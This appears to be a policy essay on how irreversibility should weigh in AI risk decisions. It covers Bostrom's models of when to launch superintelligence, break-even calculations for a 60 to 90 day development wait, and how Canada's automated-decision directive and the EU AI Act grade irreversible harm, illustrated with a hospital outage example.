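Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, take a different approach and rank types of harm. They sort more than 66 types into eleven categories and order the categories from the most irreversible to the least:

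1. environmental and ecological harm
2. physical infrastructure harm
3. physical or medical harm
4. psychological and cognitive harm
5. reputational or identity harm
6. social, cultural and political harm
7. digital and technological harm
8. legal, political or expressional harm
9. social or relational harm
10. economic and corporate harm
11. financial or occupational harm

Khan and Prithula explain each rank in about a sentence. They put environmental harm first because extinctions are often final and ecosystems may take centuries to recover, and financial harm last because compensation, new jobs and welfare payments can usually repair it. They give no scoring rule, survey or measurements for the order. They did check that the categories cover more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents, but that tests whether the list is complete and doesn't support the ranking.

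The ranking also gives each category a duration and a note on context, but many of these seem to belong to other categories. The note for infrastructure is about data breaches and software failures, while the one for bodily harm is about rebuilding infrastructure. The durations and notes match the order in which the taxonomy first lists its categories, so they were probably left in place when the categories were sorted by rank. The ranks may be as intended, but the durations beside them are unreliable.

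By this ranking, a long outage is more irreversible than a wrongful death. Khan and Prithula explain that infrastructure harm is partly reversible, though slow and expensive to repair, and that loss of life can make it irreversible. But if deaths make a dam failure irreversible, they can't be less irreversible than the failure. The order makes more sense as a comparison of averages, because bodily harm includes broken arms and bruises as well as deaths, but an average is of little use for judging a particular outcome.

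Unless every grid fails at once, a region with outside help could restore its power within a few years, and its people would then have nearly all the choices they had before. The outage's grade in the table is based on this recovery.

Authoritarian control is in the sixth category, ranked just below damage to a person's reputation in irreversibility. That order might be right if a false accusation ruins someone's name for life and the regime falls within a decade, but it would be wrong if the regime lasted a thousand years. The ranking also doesn't show how much less irreversible the sixth category is than the fifth.

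The taxonomy is more useful for showing how moral theories treat irreversibility. According to Khan and Prithula, it matters greatly to utilitarians, who add up effects over time, and to followers of John Rawls, who give priority to the worst off. It matters little in theories based on rights or duties. On those theories, a company that knowingly lets an unsafe AI system treat patients violates their rights even if every injury heals, and one can condemn a wrongful death without assessing how irreversible it is.

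### One death

A death is completely irreversible for the person who dies, in every sense including the loss of options, but it leaves society with almost all of its options. The same is true when a patient dies because caution delayed an AI-designed treatment.

A single death gets high grades for irreversibility, which is a reason not to divide AI outcomes into a small class of irreversible catastrophes and a large class of ordinary, reversible harms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) oppose a similar division among researchers. They observe that many AI safety researchers concentrate on catastrophes from future systems and treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. They propose defining the field as all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, and judging each effort on its merits.

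Their argument is about how to organise research, so it doesn't determine how much caution each harm deserves. Funders who judge each effort on its merits might still spend most of their money on preventing extinction. But extinction and a fatal medical error are both permanent, so the difference between them must lie in something else, such as the size of the loss or the fact that extinction removes every option for everyone.

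### Jobs and skills

Job losses come last in Khan and Prithula's ranking, which is plausible for one worker's income. A programmer who loses a job to AI may find another or live on benefits, so the lost income can be replaced. The evidence of large job losses is also mixed so far. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, describes early signs that total employment may not fall but that demand for beginners in creative professions is declining.

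If fewer people train for a profession now, it will have fewer experts later. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will take over a task, which can be years before it does. If those firms and individuals turn out to be wrong, the profession will have a gap that takes a generation to fill. Recovery time is therefore graded as medium, even though any one worker might recover within a year. A skill that only a few people have, such as an unrecorded craft, could disappear for good.

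*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a gradual loss of control in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the response would have to come late in the process, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

Khan and Prithula consider the harm reversible partly because governments can respond with welfare payments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such payments, while fully restoring people's incomes, may weaken their influence over their government. A government that taxes its citizens' work needs their cooperation. If it instead taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an allowance, it no longer needs that cooperation, and the citizens become dependent on the government.

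The table's entry for loss of options is "medium, possibly high" because losing some options can make other changes harder to reverse. A country where AI has replaced translators and accountants can recover the lost options by training new ones. But if no group of workers could disrupt anything by going on strike, the country may also have lost the means of reversing other changes, such as a regime's decision to stay in power. Unemployment figures and the cost of retraining might be the same in both cases.

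## Irreversible losses caused by delaying AI

The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle provides clear guidance when only one of the choices could cause a permanent loss, but often more than one could. As Sunstein writes about climate policy, "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility." An electricity company that closes its coal plants early has to sink capital into replacements. If these are nuclear plants, which people in China have defended on climate grounds, the company also risks a different irreversible harm. Every precaution takes time too, as with the Alaskan oil that reaches its users five years late.

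Slowing AI down would cause the same three kinds of loss. Governments would sink money into inspectors and monitoring equipment. A pause could also create new dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) warns that chips and algorithms might go on improving during a pause, and that AI might then advance in a riskier leap once it ended. And people would go on dying of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure.

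### Which way irreversibility points

Fisher, whom Sunstein quotes, wrote that when acting and waiting both have irreversible effects, it isn't clear in the abstract which concern should prevail. Money spent on emission controls can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait until the danger is clearer, but gases that stay in the air for centuries are a reason to start early.

Some people have concluded that uncertainty and irreversibility call for less spending on emission cuts. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated in 2000 that delaying the cuts for ten years would cost very little. Sunstein replies that waiting to learn makes sense only if little is lost in the meantime, and he thinks a great deal would be lost. He bases this view on how likely and how large the losses are on each side, since both acting and waiting involve irreversible losses.

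The losses on the two sides may still be irreversible in different senses. The table below uses the same standards as the earlier grades for AI outcomes, except that the baseline is the state people could have expected without the delay. This change is needed because the patients who die during the delay were already ill when it began.

| Loss | Restoration cost | Recovery time | Loss of options | Uniqueness |
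|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths during a delay | High | High | Low for society, total for the victims | High for each death |
| Later arrival of other benefits | Low | Low, if the delay is short | Low | Low |
| A delay that becomes a permanent ban | Low for a government willing to lift it, high for everyone else | High, by definition | Medium, possibly high | High for each death, otherwise low |
| Human extinction | High | High | High | High |

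A death caused by delaying AI rates the same as a death caused by a faulty AI system on restoration cost, recovery time and uniqueness, so these criteria give no reason to fear one more than the other. Extinction differs in its loss of options, because a society that has lost patients to a delay can still decide what to do about AI.

Keating's argument about victims whom nobody can compensate might add another difference. A developer that risks extinction imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it, whereas nobody imposes cancer on a patient. But a government that keeps a cure from a dying patient is also partly responsible for the death.

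### From astronomical waste to heart surgery

Bostrom (2003) argued earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, that if people could eventually settle other star systems, every year of slow technological progress would leave a vast number of good lives unlived. He nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters much more than speed. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of that time, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

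That calculation counts possible future people equally with existing people, and people alive today can't wait ten million years. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting stance, which considers only the interests of existing people. He compares developing superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The surgery might kill the patient, but without it the patient will probably die within months. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

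His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. With *x* as the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. That threshold depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

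The second model allows for waiting. Write *m*₀ for the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ for the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p* for the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* for the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁))

or at once, if this comes out below zero. The formula gives the following waits.

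| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts risk by 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety work proceeds at a moderate pace, because waiting is pointless if the work is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, whatever the initial risk. Many people would find it shocking to take that risk with everyone's life.

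Part of the explanation is that the model's death rate is too high for a short wait. At a constant risk of 1 in 40, 2.5 per cent of people die each year. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or only 0.76 per cent of a world population of 8.2 billion. Most people now alive will die decades from now. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and safety progress is 10 per cent a year, using 0.76 per cent in the formula lengthens the wait from eight months to about eleven years, and people should launch when the risk falls to 6 per cent. The correct wait is somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

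The correction makes less difference in Bostrom's more detailed models, where safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system they could launch and then slows down. The best policy in these models is often to pause at that point for some months or a few years. If people discount future years at 3 per cent, he finds that the best pause would not be dramatically longer even if the yearly risk of death fell to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach a launchable system quickly and then take time before launching it.

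Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When he counts each extra year for less than the one before, the waits get slightly longer. He also notes that a treatment for ageing found without superintelligence could justify a wait of as long as fifty years, since most people would live to see the end of it. He doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is.

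*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had already weighed the risk of launching against the risk of waiting, but from humanity's standpoint. Here the risk of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work again cuts the AI risk by 10 per cent a year, humanity should launch once the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent, far below the 19 per cent in Bostrom's model. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, and warned that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept more risk.

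The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can easily wait ten years for a safer launch, while most 90-year-olds can't. Bostrom infers that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a government that prioritizes the worst off has a reason to hurry. On the relational view, the ten-year delay is reversible for the 20-year-old but irreversible for most 90-year-olds.

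In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström regards Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. His criticism applies more to the 97 per cent figure than to the later models, most of which include a pause. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

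### A wait of 60 to 90 days

The delays now under discussion are much shorter than eleven years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He wants a speed limit instead. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

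Take a wait of 75 days, and suppose that it delays by 75 days the point at which AI begins to prevent 1 per cent of all deaths. The number of people who die as a result is

170,000 × 75 × 0.01 = 127,500

Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. The wait therefore breaks even if it cuts the probability of extinction by

127,500 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.0016 percentage points

or about 1 in 64,000. The 1 per cent is only an assumption, and so is the length of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would put off the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, because each new generation of models would have to wait in turn. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence.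 The second column of figures below therefore uses 150 days.

| Share of deaths that AI could prevent | Break-even cut in extinction risk, 75-day delay | 150-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00016 points | 0.00031 points |
| 1% | 0.0016 points | 0.0031 points |
| 10% | 0.016 points | 0.031 points |
| 100% | 0.16 points | 0.31 points |

If the risk of extinction from AI is 5 per cent, the wait breaks even at the 1 per cent share if it reduces that risk by one part in 3,200. Two or three extra months of testing could plausibly achieve that. If the whole risk is below 0.0016 per cent, no safety work done during the wait could make up for the deaths. The required reduction is smaller if we also value the lives of future generations. It is also smaller if we count years of life at present life expectancies, because most people who die in a given month are old.

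Some critics want much longer delays. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares to driving slightly more slowly through fog near the Grand Canyon when one ought to stop the car. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has warned of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause. For someone who shares that estimate, the break-even figure is tiny compared with the risk. But the figure rises with the length of the pause, and a short wait may reduce the risk too little to meet even a low figure.

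### The case against waiting

Opponents of delay can first object that 1 per cent is far too low. New medicines need trials and factories, so a stronger model might prevent hardly any deaths in its first year, but the share that matters is the one AI would eventually prevent. Suppose AI would prevent half of all deaths twenty years from now. If a delay puts the whole schedule back by 75 days, about 6.4 million people will die who would otherwise have lived. On Bostrom's assumptions about rejuvenation, AI would eventually prevent close to 100 per cent of deaths.

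This is a good argument if the pace of AI progress is the main limit on medicine. If clinical trials and hospital budgets are the bottleneck, delaying a model by 75 days may delay treatments by much less. Amodei's wait also applies only to using a new model to improve later ones, so medical researchers could use the new model in the meantime if the company released it to them.

The case against delay is much stronger when the delay is long. The proposed treaty against superintelligence might halt development for decades. Over thirty years, at the present rate, about 1.9 billion people would die, which is 23 per cent of the number now alive. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, the halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by 23 percentage points to save as many present lives, on average, as it lost. Someone who puts that risk at 10 per cent couldn't defend the halt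 by counting only people now alive, even if it removed the risk completely. Defenders of the treaty have to appeal to future generations, estimate a higher risk, or doubt that superintelligence would do so much for medicine. The last reply has some merit, because thirty years of ordinary research, helped by weaker AI, would prevent some of the deaths anyway.

Finally, a delay can make extinction more likely. If careful companies wait and reckless ones don't, the reckless ones may build the most powerful systems. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, and that more advanced AI might have helped against other dangers, such as new bioweapons. The break-even figure also applies to increases in risk. At the 1 per cent share, raising the risk of extinction by 1 in 64,000 would cause as many expected deaths as the medical delay. For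 a short wait, the effect on extinction risk therefore matters far more than the deaths from delayed medicine, and the main dispute is over whether waiting raises or lowers that risk.

### Whether a delay can be ended

Option value favours waiting only if people can stop waiting. A government can repeal a moratorium quickly, but it may never choose to. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. When the launch date comes, officials postpone it, and they do the same on the next date. This can happen even if nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then similar people will have replaced them.

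Some pauses are more likely than others to last too long. When the leading company uses its lead to slow down, the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grew out of a political movement against AI. Bostrom thinks an international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because a strictly enforced one would leave no country where development could continue. Amodei's waiting period would end on a set date, so the main risk is that the agency could keep extending it.

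Even a small chance that a delay becomes permanent can substantially increase the expected number of preventable deaths. About 12.75 million people die in 75 days, or one in every 640 people now alive, whereas a permanent ban would withhold AI's medical benefits from everyone now alive. If a 75-day delay has a 1 in 640 chance of becoming permanent, the expected number of preventable deaths doubles, whatever share of deaths AI could prevent. If the chance is 1 in 100, the break-even cut for the original example rises from 0.0016 to about 0.012 percentage points.

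That calculation leaves out the risk that a permanent ban would remove. Suppose the ban works and AI would otherwise have a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If AI could prevent only 1 per cent of deaths, the ban would on average save more of the people now alive than AI would have saved. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, AI would have saved about ten times as many people as the ban would.

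## How AI laws and company policies grade reversibility

Officials who apply rules about irreversible harm usually rely on a few words in a statute or form rather than calculating discount rates or break-even risks. Those words determine whether a company has two days or ten to report an accident, or whether a department needs ministers' approval to launch a system. Canada grades AI systems by reversibility before they go into use, while the European Union uses the word "irreversible" to decide how quickly a company must report that something has gone wrong.

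### Canada's four levels

Canadian federal departments must assess software before using it to make or support decisions about people, such as decisions on benefits or immigration. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts these systems into four levels. For each level, the 2023 version describes how reversible and long-lasting a decision's effects are likely to be, and sets out duties.

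| Level | Typical impacts | Outside review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | "Reversible and brief" | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II | "Likely reversible and short-term" | At least one expert, or a peer-reviewed article | The system may decide alone | None |
| III | "Difficult to reverse" and ongoing | As for Level II | A person | The department's most senior civil servant |
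| IV | "Irreversible and perpetual" | At least two experts, or a peer-reviewed article | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A higher grade brings stricter duties here, though these mostly involve scrutiny. A department can still launch a Level IV system if ministers agree.

"Difficult to reverse" describes how much effort or money it takes to undo a harm, and the range from "brief" to "perpetual" describes how long recovery takes. Neither covers whether the harm removes future options or destroys something unique. Both also pair a harm's size with its permanence, as if larger harms were usually more permanent. But a small harm can be perpetual, such as a wrongly refused $40 payment that nobody ever makes good, and a grave one can be brief, such as a week of wrongful detention.

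The assessment form handles this better. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists separate questions on reversibility and duration, each with four possible answers. Other questions cover the effects on people's rights, health and income, so an official can record that a harm is small but permanent, or grave but brief.

### What permanence adds to the score

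The form turns these answers into points. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25 per cent of the maximum is at Level I, and one that scores above 75 per cent is at Level IV.

Reversibility has little influence on the total score. In an assessment made with an earlier version of the form, "reversible" and "brief" each scored one point. If the other answers to each question score two, three and four, a system whose effects are irreversible and perpetual scores six points more than one whose effects are reversible and brief. Six points is 3.6 per cent of the maximum score, while each level covers about 25 per cent of it. The two answers can therefore change a system's level only if its score is already close to a boundary.

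A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for mitigation measures, such as testing its data and keeping an audit trail, may deduct 15 per cent from the system's risk score. This deduction is larger than six points for every system above Level I. For a system with 130 points, it is 19.5 points, enough to move the system from Level IV to Level III.

The scoring doesn't fit the amplifier view either. On that view, permanence should add more to a grave harm than to a trivial one, but the form adds the same six points for permanence whether the decision concerns a small tax credit or removal from the country.

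An older description of the tool by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat said the levels were "distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". The current description also lists the context and the risk from the data. This is closer to how the scoring works, but it no longer presents reversibility as what separates the levels.

The instructions for uncertain answers are harder to defend, because officials who don't know an answer have to select the option with the lowest score. A department that doesn't know whether it could reverse a system's effects therefore records them as reversible, when a precautionary rule would require the opposite. The department has to complete the form again before launch, when it should know more, but the same instruction applies then. Officials would have a reason to find out the answers if unknown ones received the highest score.

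### A reversible mistake that nobody reverses

The assessment that scored one point for each answer concerns employment insurance. Officers may have to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a claim, and about 300,000 such tasks come in each year. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases where the model predicts no change.

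The department reports that the model identifies such cases correctly 90 per cent of the time. In its view, the worst outcome is that someone entitled to more money is classed as "no change". It rated the effects as reversible and brief, and explained that rating with a paragraph about reducing the backlog that it also used to answer several other questions.

The department can reverse an underpayment, since it has the money and the records. If a claimant inquires, an officer will recalculate the payment. Random manual checks may also catch some errors. But a claimant who never inquires and whose file nobody checks will stay underpaid, perhaps permanently.

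The system's low grade, Level I, makes this more likely. At that level, the 2023 directive requires a general explanation online but no notice to the people affected, so claimants may not realise they have anything to ask about. A consultation draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have required a plain-language notice at every level. Such a notice would help because the effects of this kind of error are brief only if somebody notices it.

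### Irreversible disruption in the EU's AI Act

In the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the definition of a serious incident applies the word "irreversible" to only one kind of harm. The European Commission (2025) repeats the definition in its draft guidance on reporting. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- someone's death, or grave damage to their health;
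- a "serious and irreversible disruption" in the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A serious disruption of the power supply counts as a serious incident only if it is also irreversible, while serious harm to a forest counts even if the forest will grow back. If a faulty AI system blacks out a region for three weeks, the blackout may not be a serious incident unless it also leads to one of the other three outcomes.

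The word also affects the deadline. Article 73, in the copy published as Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, ties the time allowed for a report to the severity of the incident. RSM, an accounting and consulting firm, gives the deadlines under the draft guidance:

- 15 days from when the company becomes aware of the incident, as the standard;
- 10 days if the incident may have caused a death;
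- 2 days for widespread violations of fundamental rights, or for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

A company has five times as long to report a death as to report an irreversible disruption, so the deadlines can't be based on how irreversible the harm is. They make more sense if they are based on how many people are at risk until the authorities are told. A power grid failure can affect millions of people, and other operators may be running the same software.

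But that reason applies to any serious disruption, and it is strongest when there is still time to limit the damage. For example, engineers from elsewhere can help restart a grid that is down but repairable. Because the rule requires irreversibility, the authorities get the earliest warning of the disruptions they are least able to repair.

The draft guidance covers only high-risk AI systems. Companies whose general-purpose models present a systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*). The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* describes the chapter as one way for makers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations.

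A company that signs the code adopts similar deadlines as its own policy. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, reasonable suspicion is enough to start the two-day period, and a company without all the facts should report what it knows and record what is missing.

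### Restoring people to their earlier situation

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, includes "remediability" in its guidance for assessing how severe a project's effects might be. It defines this as how far the people harmed can be restored to a position "at least the same as, or equivalent to" their earlier one. The institute credits the definition to Principle 14 of the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011).

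Unlike the phrases in the AI Act and the Canadian directive, this definition specifies a baseline and an affected party. It also allows substitutes, since an equivalent situation is enough. Transferring the same sum back fully restores a bank customer whose account an AI system empties, but a community that loses a sacred grove may reasonably deny that anything is equivalent. The definition doesn't specify who decides what is equivalent, and if the company responsible may declare its own offer equivalent, few harms will count as irremediable.

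The choice of baseline creates another problem. Suppose surgery would have cured a patient's back pain in March, but an AI failure delays it until June. In April the patient is in the same condition as before the failure, so a rule that only requires restoring the earlier condition, read literally, would require nothing. Comparing the patient's condition with what it would have been without the failure accounts for the lost months, but it also revives the objection that every harm is irreversible, because lost time can't be restored. A workable rule could use the patient's expected health as the baseline for repair and compensate separately for the pain in the meantime.

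The institute also warns that cumulative effects are harder to detect than direct ones, because they build up in small steps. People who gradually lose a skill or an institution may struggle to say what their situation was "before the impact".

### Twenty-four days on paper

Suppose a network of twelve hospitals uses an AI system to assign beds and rank emergency patients. One night the system corrupts its own database and the patient records connected to it. Staff work on paper for 24 days. The hospitals postpone 4,000 operations and send ambulances elsewhere, and six patients die who would otherwise have lived. Using backups, technicians eventually recover everything except the last two days of test results.

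The deaths resulted from diverted ambulances, but an indirect link is enough to make this a serious incident under the AI Act. The company that supplied the system therefore has at most ten days to report it. This assumes that the system counts as high-risk, that the Act's duties for such systems already apply and that the network is critical infrastructure.

Whether it has only two depends on what "irreversible" means. If it means that the hospitals can never operate normally again, the outage is reversible, and so is almost any disruption, since people rebuild even bombed hospitals. If it means that some of the loss can't be recovered, the missing test results make the outage irreversible, but nearly every serious disruption would then be irreversible too. Under a reading between these two, the outage would be irreversible if the hospitals can't restore the service before patients suffer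 lasting harm.

On the second day, nobody knows how long the outage will last or whether the backups work. The company would do better to report at once than to wait for an answer and miss the deadline, since RSM notes that an incomplete first report is acceptable and a needless one does little harm. The code also includes reasonable suspicion, which helps if it covers suspicion about whether the damage is permanent as well as about its cause.

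The Canadian directive applies to administrative decisions by federal institutions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes these as decisions that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. This example assumes that a federal health service runs the hospitals and that assigning a bed is such a decision. Officials would complete the form before launch, so they would have to imagine the outage.

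An outage might not count under reversibility at all, because the form's questions concern the impacts of a decision and the system makes no decisions during an outage. The closest question is whether a non-automated alternative would be available if the system were down for an extended period. The 2023 directive also requires recovery plans at the higher levels. That requirement would have helped these patients most, but the 2024 draft omits it.

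If officials do include the outage, they have to give one answer to each question that covers both the six deaths and the 4,000 postponed operations. The effects are "likely reversible" for the typical patient but "irreversible" in the worst case. On duration, the highest answer is that "most impacts are perpetual", which is false because most patients will have their operations within months, so the duration answer won't reflect the deaths. Under the scoring assumed earlier, choosing "irreversible" instead of "likely reversible" adds two points out of 169.

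Remediability gives the clearest result because it applies to each affected person. Most of the 4,000 patients can be restored to a situation at least as good as before, but the six who died cannot, and others may have become permanently worse while they waited.

| Instrument | The 24-day outage | The six deaths | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A serious incident in its own right only if "irreversible" | A serious incident, with no test of reversibility | A report within two days or ten |
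| Canadian form | One answer covers both | One answer covers both | A few points, which rarely change the level |
| Remediability | Remediable for most patients | Irremediable | A higher severity for the deaths, but no duty of its own |

### Missing entries

Someone who calls a harm irreversible should specify five things, and each of the three scales covers only some of them. The most obvious gap is the budget. Under all three, it is unclear whether a harm counts as reversible when someone could pay for the repair but nobody has promised to.

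| | Canadian directive and form | AI Act and code | Remediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not stated | Not stated | The situation before the impact |
| Affected party | Individuals and communities in general | Not stated for infrastructure | Those affected |
| Time horizon | Rough steps, from brief to perpetual | Not stated | Not stated |
| Slow recovery distinguished from none | Yes | No | No |
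| Duty that a higher grade brings | More review, a human decision, higher approval | A faster report | None by itself |

The Canadian form makes the most useful distinction, between effects that last years and effects that never end, but gives it almost no weight. The AI Act's distinction has real influence, but nobody can apply it in time. The EU could replace "irreversible" with a test of expected duration, for example any serious disruption that the operator can't confidently expect to end within three days. The hospitals could have applied that test on the second day. Regulators would receive more reports, including some about outages that ended sooner than expected, but earlier warnings seem worth the extra reports.

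Canada could make a simple improvement by letting a single grave and permanent effect set a minimum level, whatever the total score. That minimum should also depend on how likely the effect is, or nearly every large system would end up at Level IV.

AI models have even less time to interpret written instructions, because they have to apply them while they work. The specification in *SIGMA* tells a model to accept a worse expected outcome for less variance where consequences may be irreversible, but that instruction has no grades between reversible and irreversible. Suppose an AI agent is repairing the hospitals' servers. A quick repair would end the outage today but has a 1 per cent chance of permanently destroying the records, which would eventually cause 50 deaths. A slow repair carries no such risk but takes another week, during which one or two more patients would die if deaths continued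 at the outage's current rate.

The quick repair leads to 0.5 deaths on average, and the slow one to 1.75. Taken literally, the specification favours the slow repair because its results vary less. But deaths during the week of the slow repair are as irreversible as deaths caused by losing the records, so irreversibility gives the agent no reason to prefer the slow repair.
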